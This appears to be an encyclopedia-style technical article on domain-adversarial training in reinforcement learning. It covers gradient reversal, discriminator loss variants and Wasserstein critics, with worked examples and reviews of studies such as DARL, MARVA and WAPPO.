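# Adversarial penalties that hide the training level or domain from an agent's features

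## Agents, training levels and learned features

In machine learning, an adversarial invariance penalty is an extra term in a training objective that rewards a network for keeping the source of its input out of its internal features. Each labelled source of observations is called a domain, and it can be a game level, a background, a simulator or the real world. The penalty is useful in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, because agents usually train in a small number of places, such as a few hundred levels of a video game or a simulator with a handful of backgrounds. They can learn to recognise those places and act on what worked there, and then fail somewhere new. To counter this, a second network learns to detect the domain from the agent's features, while the agent learns to make the detection fail.

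### Policies, values and PPO

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as one frame of a game, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. Each observation comes from an underlying state, which is the full situation of the environment, including where the player stands, how fast it is moving and which enemies are near. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written as probabilities, $\pi(a|s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$.

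The goal of training is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ just under 1. The value function $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onward under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the agent first takes action $a$, and the difference between them is the advantage:

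$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Value measures how good a situation is, while advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that situation. For example, the value is high one step from the goal, but if every action leads to the goal, all the advantages are zero.

When observations are images, an encoder network first turns each one into a feature vector, a list of numbers. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) used 50 of them. Two small networks then take these features as input. The policy network outputs action probabilities, and the value network estimates the value. Methods that train both together are called actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor and the value network as the critic. The two can share an encoder or have separate ones. Agents that learn from images usually share one because,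 as Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explain in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's gradients are sparse and noisy, and the value network's gradients give the encoder a denser signal. But any information needed to estimate the value then ends up in the features the policy uses.

The standard example of an actor-critic method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. In each round, the current policy first plays for a fixed number of steps in several parallel copies of the environment. From the rewards and the value network's estimates, the algorithm computes an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for every action in the batch. It then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy to increase

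$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Actions with positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so, up to a point. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that has already become 1.2 times as likely earns nothing more by becoming likelier still. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* treats this as a cheap approximation to a trust region, meaning an explicit limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Some limit is clearly necessary. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit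 at all.

After these passes PPO discards the batch, and the new policy collects another. Data collected this way is called on-policy, and its distribution shifts whenever the policy changes. For example, an agent that learns to clear the first ditch starts to see what lies behind it. The encoder of a PPO agent therefore gets a different mix of frames after every round, unlike an image classifier, which trains on a fixed dataset.

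### What an agent gains by recognising a level

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games whose levels are generated by a program. An integer seed fixes each level's layout, artwork, and where and when the enemies appear. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions. Under the easy protocol, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested, with no further learning, on its average return over the full distribution of levels. *DRED* (2024) leaves the 200 training levels out of the test, which can hardly change the score because the generator can produce a near-endless supply of others. With the recommended PPO settings, one batch is 16,384 steps, so a full run takes about 1,500 rounds of collecting data and updating the agent.

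How badly agents overfit depends on how many levels they get. In CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen, the player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching a saw or an enemy. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on level sets of different sizes, for 256 million steps each. With a network design called IMPALA, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

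| Training levels | Solved in training (%) | Solved in test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

So the game is learnable, and the agent struggles with 100 levels because of what it learns from so few. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best policy for a finite set of levels identifies the level and then replays the actions that work in it. Suppose that only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. An agent that detects this pattern can take the next ledge at a running jump, because the landing is safe in that level. In a new level with the same opening, the jump may end on a saw. Background artwork can identify a level just as well.

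Their CoinRun experiment fits this account. An agent trained on 500 levels, where the coin is worth 10, had an average return of 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 on those 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. When it reached the coin in the 500 levels, it took 4.65 more steps on average than the first agent, though with a wide spread. The memorising policy is faster and scores higher on its training levels, so reward on those levels favours it over the desired policy.

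Some cues track progress through a game but are of little use for identifying the level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and found that the scoreboard and timer drew much of the network's attention. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

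### Environments that differ only in looks

How the levels differ determines whether an agent loses anything when its features no longer show the level. The most favorable case is a block MDP family. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) defines a block MDP family as a set of environments that share the hidden states, the actions, the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ and the reward function $R$. The environments differ only in the emission function $q_e(x|s)$, which gives the probability of observing $x$ when environment $e$ is in hidden state $s$. The definition also requires that no observation can arise from two different states. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and a single frame is always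 enough to identify the state.

New wallpaper in a kitchen changes what a dishwashing robot sees, but not how it should wash the dishes. Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, use a version of the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. In one domain, the cart and pole are green and the background is pink. In the other, the cart is brown, and the pole and background are green. The physics is identical, and the right push depends only on the position and motion of the cart and pole.

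The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that if an encoder maps every observation to its hidden state, any policy that is optimal in the training environments is also optimal in the rest of the family. Training on reward alone does not produce such an encoder. Song and colleagues built a linear control problem in which every observation has two parts, one that looks the same in all levels and a much larger one that looks different in each. The state can be recovered from either part, so with a single training level, a policy gets the same score whether it uses the common part, the level-specific part or any mixture. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific component, so a gap between training and test must remain.

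Even under the block assumption, generalisation may be impossible if the emission functions have nothing in common, because the training environments then don't show what a new one will look like. The assumption fails if one image can stand for two different states, and a value network that sees only the image then has no single correct value to learn for it.

Procgen levels differ in more than appearance. In the Maze game, the seed sets the size of the maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In BossFight, it sets the boss's health and the number of rounds. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe each level by a context that is fixed for the whole episode and can change the rewards, transitions and starting state as well as the appearance. Levels can also differ in length. Raileanu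 and Fergus show two Ninja levels with equivalent opening screens that take 24 and 50 steps to finish, so the equivalent openings have different values.

In a block MDP family, a policy does not need the level's identity to choose an action once the state is known. This is not guaranteed when the dynamics or rewards vary between levels. If the cart's motor is twice as strong in the domain with the green background, the colour carries information about how hard to push, and an encoder that drops it makes the task harder. The formalism also allows the layout and the motor to be included in the state, but then different levels contain different states, and a feature that describes the state well will reveal something about the level.

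### Level information and the discriminator

Mutual information puts a number on how much a feature gives away. For features $Z$ and level identity $L$ it is

$$I(Z;L) = \sum_{z,l} p(z,l)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,l)}{p(z)\,p(l)},$$

and with this logarithm the unit is the bit. It is zero exactly when the features and the level are statistically independent.

A simple case has two equally common levels, one with a blue background and one with a black background, and an encoder with a single yes-or-no feature. If the feature is "the background is blue", it identifies the level and $I(Z;L)$ is 1 bit. If it is "there is a gap ahead" and gaps appear in half the frames of both levels, $I(Z;L)$ is 0. If gaps instead appear in 75% of the blue level's frames and 25% of the black level's, the same feature carries about 0.19 bits of level information, although a player needs it to know when to jump. With 200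 equally common levels, the maximum $I(Z;L)$ is about 7.6 bits. Real features are continuous, so Garcin and colleagues estimate $I(Z;L)$ from samples with a nearest-neighbour method. They also prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test returns that grows with $I(Z;L)$.

Adversarial methods train a discriminator network on labelled feature vectors to tell which domain they came from or, in Raileanu and Fergus's version, which of two moments in an episode came first. A confusion loss added to the encoder's objective rewards it for making the discriminator less accurate. One common design does this by reversing the discriminator's gradient. Both networks keep learning, so once the encoder stops encoding background colour, the discriminator may start using wall texture, which the encoder's next updates then work to remove. The agent must also keep training on its ordinary objective,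 because otherwise the encoder could reduce any discriminator to chance by outputting the same vector for every frame. Ideally, the discriminator ends up at chance while the features remain good enough to play the game, though a different network might still be able to identify the level from them.

### What data the training can use

Studies of these penalties differ in what the agent can access before the test, so comparing their results requires taking this into account. Li and colleagues train on several labelled domains and test on unseen ones. Their agents control simulated bodies in front of four different backgrounds while a discriminator learns to identify the background, and the test uses two new backgrounds. The aim is to learn features that ignore new backgrounds as well as the differences among the original four, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Procgen's easy protocol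 has the same setup, with 200 seeds available as labels.

Roy and Konidaris use one source domain and observations from the target domain. The agent acts and collects reward only in the source. The target images arrive in random order, with no rewards and no matching source images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish source from target. This setting is easier than one with an unseen test domain, because the encoder trains on images from the domain where the agent will be tested.

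Robotics often has simulation plus some real data. The real data here usually consist of demonstrations with recorded actions, so they can train the policy directly. *HyperSim* (2026) mixes the two sources in a behavioural cloning loss, which measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

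Here $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from simulation. At $\alpha = 1$ the robot trains only in simulation, while co-training sets $\alpha$ slightly below 1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) uses about 3,000 simulated trajectories and only 50 human demonstrations in the target domain for each task. Some of its experiments replace the real world with a second simulator, so that the gap between the domains can be visual only, physical only or both. The two domains belong to one block MDP family if the gap is purely visual, but not if the physics differs, in which case the best action may depend on which domain the robot is in.

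## Gradient reversal from a domain classifier

The usual way to train an encoder against a discriminator comes from image recognition. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained a network to classify real photographs of traffic signs. They trained it simultaneously on 100,000 synthetic pictures with labels for 43 classes and on real photographs without labels, so it learned the classes from the synthetic pictures alone. A discriminator, which they call a domain classifier, learned to tell from the features which set a picture came from, while the encoder's updates made this harder. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 74.0% without the discriminator to 88.7% with it.

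Ajakan, Germain and colleagues published the same idea three months later in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) and tested it on classifying the sentiment of texts. The two groups then wrote a joint paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which gives the fullest account of domain-adversarial neural networks (DANNs).

### One training step

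Call the encoder's parameters $\theta_f$, those of the label predictor $\theta_y$ and those of the discriminator $\theta_d$. With $L_y$ as the loss for predicting the class and $L_d$ as the discriminator's loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \left[\sum_{\text{source}} L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)\ -\ \lambda \sum_{\text{both}} L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right].$$

Because $L_d$ has a minus sign, the discriminator maximises the expression by reducing $L_d$, while the encoder minimises it by increasing $L_d$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_d$ relative to the task loss $L_y$. In a reinforcement learning agent, the policy or value loss replaces $L_y$.

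Training software normally minimizes the loss over all parameters, but this objective needs the encoder to increase the discriminator's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky handled this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass, the layer copies the features unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. The discriminator comes after the layer, so its own gradient is unaffected, and a single forward and backward pass is enough to update all the networks.

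A step small enough to do by hand has one feature, $z = 0.5$, which the encoder produced from an image of domain 1. The discriminator has a single weight, $w = 2$. Its probability for domain 1 is $p = \sigma(wz)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The forward pass gives

$$p = \sigma(1) = 0.73, \qquad L_d = -\ln 0.73 = 0.31.$$

On the way back, the gradient for the feature is

$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial z} = (p-1)\,w = -0.27 \times 2 = -0.54.$$

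The gradient is negative, so a larger $z$ would lower the discriminator's loss, since larger values look more like domain 1. Without the reversal layer, gradient descent would increase $z$ and make the domains easier to tell apart. With $\lambda = 1$, the layer changes the gradient to $+0.54$, so the encoder's update lowers $z$. The gradient for the discriminator's own weight is $(p-1)z = -0.13$, so that weight rises slightly.

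Suppose the feature can be updated directly. With a learning rate of 0.1, $z$ drops to 0.446 and $w$ rises to 2.013, and the discriminator's probability for the true domain falls from 0.73 to 0.71. In practice, training updates the encoder's weights rather than the feature itself, and it adds the task-loss gradient to the reversed gradient, so a feature that the task needs may not change.

At the start of training, the discriminator knows nothing and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise the reversal strength gradually, with

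$$\lambda(t) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10t}} - 1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The rise is quick: $\lambda$ is 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point.

Ganin and Lempitsky's results depended heavily on the pair of domains. A network trained on handwritten digits with plain backgrounds got 57.5% right when such digits appeared over patches of colour photographs. Gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%, while training on the target's own labels gave 98.9%. With photographs of house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target, gradient reversal raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1%. It failed in the opposite direction. They suggest this is because a network trained only on the handwritten digits put the two sets in clearly separate parts of the feature space, whereas one trained on the more varied house numbers already mixed them.

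### Three losses for the encoder

In the worked step, the reversed gradient is $(1-p)w$. If the encoder had produced $z = 3$ instead, $p$ would be 0.998 and the gradient would be 0.005, less than a hundredth of its earlier value. The encoder therefore gets almost no signal when the discriminator classifies the domain correctly with high confidence, which is when the feature reveals the most about it.

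*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in a network that generates images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The remedy was to train the generator with flipped labels. For an encoder, this means minimising the loss the discriminator would have if the image came from the other domain, which is $-\ln(1-p)$ for an image of domain 1.

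A third option is to train the encoder to make the discriminator assign nearly equal probabilities to all domains, as Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) do in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*. With two domains, the loss is $-\tfrac12\ln p - \tfrac12\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The table gives the gradient that reaches the feature $z$ of an image from domain 1 under each loss, again with $w = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. A positive gradient lowers $z$.

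| Feature $z$ | Probability $p$ of the true domain | Reversal, $(1-p)w$ | Flipped labels, $pw$ | Maximum uncertainty, $(p-\tfrac12)w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.005 | −1.00 |

Flipped labels and maximum uncertainty both fix the weak signal in the top row. The lower rows show that reversal and flipped labels still push this image's feature towards values that look like the other domain at $z = 0$, where the discriminator is already guessing. Reversal pushes hardest of all once the discriminator is confidently wrong. An image from domain 0 with the same feature gets a push in the opposite direction, so the pushes cancel on average if the two domains have the same features equally often. Until then, they can overshoot. Only the maximum-uncertainty loss stops pushing an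 image's feature when the discriminator is at chance on that image.

In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) compared the three adversarial losses in theory and warned that flipped labels lead to oscillation if the features of both domains are changing. They still used flipped labels because they froze the source encoder and trained a separate one for the target, so only the target features changed. An agent usually has one encoder for all its levels, so the features of every level change at once.

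In practice, the choice has mattered less than the table suggests. Ganin and Lempitsky tried flipped labels and saw no significant improvement over reversal. Li and colleagues tried the maximum-uncertainty loss in a reinforcement learning agent and got slightly lower test rewards, with slightly more variation between runs. Training was also slower because the discriminator and encoder need separate backward passes with this loss. A training episode took 30.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for reversal and 20.4 for the same agent without a discriminator.

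### What an optimal discriminator measures

Suppose the encoder stays fixed and the discriminator trains until it cannot improve. Let $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ be the densities of the features in the two domains, and let both domains be equally common. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(z) = \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z) + p_1(z)}$$

as its probability for domain 1. If a certain feature value is three times as common in domain 1 as in domain 0, the best answer for it is 75%. Putting $D^*$ back into the discriminator's loss gives an average of

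$$\ln 2 - \text{JS}(p_0, p_1).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $m = \tfrac12(p_0+p_1)$ and takes the mean of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, $\tfrac12\text{KL}(p_0\|m) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(p_1\|m)$. Here $\text{KL}(p\|m)$ is the average of $\ln(p/m)$ over samples from $p$. JS lies between 0 and $\ln 2$ (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and an optimal discriminator then assigns each domain probability $\tfrac12$, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An encoder that raises the loss of an optimal discriminator therefore lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains.

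For two equally common levels, this divergence equals the level information $I(Z;L)$. The feature "there is a gap ahead" from the earlier example carries 0.19 bits, or 0.13 in natural logarithms, so the best discriminator has a loss of 0.56. A real discriminator is never quite optimal, so its loss is higher than the minimum, and an estimate calculated from it understates how much the features reveal about the level.

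The Jensen-Shannon divergence also does not measure how far apart the two sets of features are when they do not overlap at all. It equals $\ln 2$ at any distance, so moving the sets a little closer does not change it. The Wasserstein distance does fall when they move closer, and this is the main argument for using it instead.

### A bound with a term the penalty cannot reach

The theoretical case for all this rests on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples,

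$$\varepsilon_T(h) \ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \varepsilon^*.$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ depends on the classifiers under consideration. Any two of them disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest difference between these shares for any pair. The last term is the joint error,

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{h'} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right],$$

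the combined error of the single classifier $h^*$ that does best on both domains together.

The bound holds because, in the target, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often in the target than in the source. In the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

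Ganin and colleagues roughly estimate the distance as $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is a discriminator's error rate. The estimate is 0 for a discriminator at chance and 2 for a perfect one. At 2, the bound on the target error is at least 100%, so it is uninformative. Training on the task reduces the first term of the bound, and the adversarial penalty reduces the second. Neither controls the joint error, and measuring it would require the missing target labels.

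The joint error can even grow because of the penalty. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example in which each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5.

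The rule that labels an input 1 if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so the joint error is 0. If the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and 1 below 0.5 in the target. Any output a classifier gives for a feature is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and a classifier that makes no errors in the source gets everything wrong in the target.

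A milder version of this problem occurs when the domains need the same answers in different proportions. If the features have the same distribution in two levels, a classifier that uses them will output "jump" equally often in both. If jumping is right in 25% of frames in one level and 75% in the other, a classifier that makes no errors in the first level is wrong in at least half the frames of the second. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows more generally that, with perfectly matched feature distributions and no source error, the target error is at least half the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions.

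The theorem is only an analogy for agents, because it assumes fixed distributions, whereas an agent's mistakes change what it sees next. It still helps show which experiments could fail this way. If the agent collects reward in every training domain, the task loss covers all of them, and an encoder that matched a falling pole in one domain with an upright pole in another would make the value estimates worse. If the target domain provides only images, as in Roy and Konidaris's setting, nothing in the objective rules out such a mismatch.

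### An early failure on a jumping game

Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, tried an adversarial penalty on a very simple game. A grey rectangle moves right across a black screen and has to jump over a white one. It clears the obstacle only if it jumps at one exact distance from it. Varying the obstacle's position and the floor's height gives 1,271 tasks. The agent trained on 6 of them and was tested on the other 1,265.

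The baseline agent, trained without any extra measures, solved all its training tasks and 36 of the test tasks, or 2.8%. The adversarial version added a discriminator that learned to identify the task from a hidden layer, while the agent learned to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's output. This objective is closely related to the maximum-uncertainty loss, although its gradient again fades when the discriminator is certain. The agent still solved the training tasks, and its features no longer visibly clustered by task in a two-dimensional plot, but it did no better than the baseline on new tasks. Changing the size of the discriminator or attaching it to other layers made no difference.

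With data augmentation, in contrast, the agent solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265. The researchers placed the game screen at a random position inside a larger black image, so absolute positions stopped being useful and the agent had to use the distance to the obstacle.

An encoder could satisfy the penalty without learning a rule that generalises. It could memorise the right jumping point for each of the six training tasks and output the same "jump now" feature at all six. The discriminator could not identify the task from this feature, but the encoder would not have learned when to jump an obstacle in a seventh position. The tasks differ in layout as well as appearance, which makes this a harder test than a change of background.

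### Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Li and colleagues had more success with backgrounds. Their method, DARL, adds gradient reversal to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. SAC is off-policy, which means it can learn from old experience. DARL trains on samples from a store of up to 100,000 past steps, so its data change less abruptly than PPO's.

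The value network in SAC estimates $Q(s,a)$. Its loss, $L_Q$, is the squared difference between this estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. That value comes from a slowly updated copy of the network and includes a bonus for randomness. DARL trains the encoder, the value network and the discriminator together on

$$L = L_Q + \beta L_D.$$

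Here $L_D$ is the negative log-probability that the discriminator gives to the correct background, and $\beta$ balances the two losses. The gradient of $L_D$ passes through the reversal layer before it reaches the encoder. The policy's loss never reaches the encoder, so the policy network learns to act on features shaped only by the value loss and the discriminator. DARL uses Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule for $\lambda$ and spreads it over the first million environment steps, so the reversal has nearly half its full strength after 100,000 steps.

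The discriminator is a small network that passes the 50 features through one hidden layer of 100 units and outputs a probability for each of the four training backgrounds. The agent's input is three consecutive frames, randomly cropped from 100 by 100 to 84 by 84 pixels as data augmentation. The main baseline, SAC, uses the same cropping.

The experiments covered four control tasks, including a running cheetah and a walker, with three random seeds for each. All the backgrounds were still images, and the two test backgrounds differed from the training ones in colour and in the shape of their lines. DARL had higher test rewards than SAC on all four tasks and a smaller gap between training and test rewards. On some tasks, its training rewards were also higher. It also beat DrQ, which averages value estimates over several augmented copies of each image.

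Li and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, with six moving backgrounds: five videos of natural scenes or traffic and one animation of bouncing balls. For each agent, they chose the environment whose average features were furthest from those in training. On the cheetah task, SAC lost 74.1% of its performance in its furthest environment, and DARL lost 23.5%. Because the environment was chosen separately for each agent, the two figures may come from different backgrounds.

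This is decent evidence that gradient reversal can help with new backgrounds, but it comes from a small study presented as preliminary work. Three seeds are few for reinforcement learning, the main results appear only as curves, and the two test images resemble the training ones in style. The published settings omit the value of $\beta$, which sets the penalty's strength. There is also no comparison with augmentation that changes the background, such as by blending random pictures into the frames, which is the obvious rival given the result on the jumping game. The plots in which DARL's features overlap across backgrounds are weaker evidence than the rewards, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a discriminator would find.

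### Gradient reversal as an add-on

Later work has used the main idea of DARL, from early 2021, as one component among several. *MARVA* (Schenkel and Ramos, 2025) adds it to MaDi, a method that puts a small masking network in front of the encoder. This network learns from the value loss alone which parts of the image to dim. Since this signal is sparse, the mask may let through some traces of the background. MARVA therefore attaches a discriminator to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. It also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two masked versions of the same frame and pushes them away from those of other frames. A second variant includes DropBlock, which blanks out connected regions of the network's internal feature maps during training.

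Schenkel and Ramos tested it only on the walker task, with three seeds and 500,000 training steps. The table shows average returns and standard deviations on three sets of distracting test environments.

| Method | Easy videos | Hard videos | Distracting Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaDi | 895 ± 24 | 504 ± 33 | 570 ± 49 |
| MARVA | 872 ± 36 | 550 ± 120 | 586 ± 80 |
| MARVA with DropBlock | 844 ± 77 | 599 ± 145 | 622 ± 49 |

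MARVA's averages are higher than MaDi's in the two harder sets and lower in the easy one. Without DropBlock, the gain on hard videos is 46 points with a standard deviation of 120, so the gain could easily be chance. With DropBlock, the gain is 95 points, again smaller than the standard deviation. None of the full-length runs used gradient reversal without the contrastive loss, so even a real gain could not be attributed to the discriminator. The paper also does not specify which domains the discriminator learns to tell apart.

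A more recent approach leaves the background information in the features and trains the policy to cope with it. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov et al., 2026) found that new backgrounds mostly shift an encoder's features along the few directions in which those features varied most during training. The paper's method adds random noise along those directions while the agent learns, and it needs no discriminator or domain labels. It did better than RAD, the augmentation method that DARL builds on, in four of the five Procgen games tested.

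## Wasserstein confusion between a source and a target domain

With gradient reversal, the encoder's training signal fades when the discriminator can tell the domains apart with near certainty. Roy and Konidaris replace the discriminator with a network that estimates how far apart the source and target features are. Their method, Wasserstein Adversarial Proximal Policy Optimization (WAPPO), appeared as a preprint in June 2020 and a conference paper in 2021. It trains an agent in one source domain to work in one target domain, using only images from the target.

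### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats two distributions as piles of sand. It is the least work that will reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the distance it travels. For feature distributions $p_s$ in the source domain and $p_t$ in the target domain,

$$W_1(p_s,p_t) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\,\|u-v\|.$$

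The transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand moves from each point $u$ to each point $v$. It must use up the whole first pile and build exactly the second. The feature "there is a gap ahead" is again 1 for yes and 0 for no. If gaps appear in 75% of the frames in one domain and 25% in the other, half of the sand has to move from 1 to 0, so the distance is 0.5.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, compare this distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence using two parallel lines. Their example fits the pole-balancing task if the encoder outputs two features, the brightness of the background and the angle of the pole. Brightness is constant within a domain while the angle varies, so on a plot each domain's features form a vertical line. Suppose that the angles have the same distribution in both domains and that the lines are $\theta$ apart. The cheapest plan moves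 every point straight across, which gives

$$W_1 = |\theta|, \qquad \text{JS} = \begin{cases}\ln 2 & \text{if } \theta \neq 0\\ 0 & \text{if } \theta = 0.\end{cases}$$

As the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.1, the Wasserstein distance shrinks with it, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at 0.69 until the lines coincide. An encoder that follows the gradient of $W_1$ steadily makes the two brightness values more alike, whereas the gradient of the divergence is zero at every $\theta$ other than 0. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove more generally that when a network produces the samples, $W_1$ changes continuously with the network's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither property is guaranteed for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

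Distributions that barely overlap are common in reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent learning to imitate an expert, which at first visits states the expert never visited. Still, flipped labels would also keep the encoder's signal strong in such cases.

### Estimating the distance with a network

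Searching through all transport plans is infeasible for the features of a large network. A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives the same distance in another form:

$$W_1(p_s,p_t) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_s}[f(u)] - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_t}[f(v)].$$

The function $f$ assigns a number to each feature vector. It must satisfy the Lipschitz condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$, which means that $|f(u)-f(v)| \le \|u-v\|$ for any two vectors $u$ and $v$.

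Half of the theorem takes one line to prove. For any transport plan $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(u)] - \mathbb{E}[f(v)] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[f(u)-f(v)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\|u-v\|,$$

so no permitted $f$ can score more than the cost of the cheapest plan. The harder half is that some $f$ reaches this cost. With the parallel lines, it is easy to find one. If the source line is the brighter one, the function that simply returns the brightness scores exactly $\theta$. The Lipschitz condition is essential here, because without it, doubling $f$ would double the score and there would be no maximum.

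A Wasserstein critic is a network trained to approximate this $f$. To limit its slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clip every weight to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update. They call this a "clearly terrible" way to enforce the condition but use it because it is simple. Clipping limits the slope to an unknown constant $K$, so the network estimates an unknown multiple of the distance. The main alternative to clipping is a penalty on the network's gradient.

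Unlike a discriminator, a Wasserstein critic can safely be trained to its optimum before each update of the other network. Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated this on two bell-shaped distributions. The discriminator soon separated them and its gradient vanished over most of the range, while the critic's output became nearly linear and kept a usable gradient everywhere.

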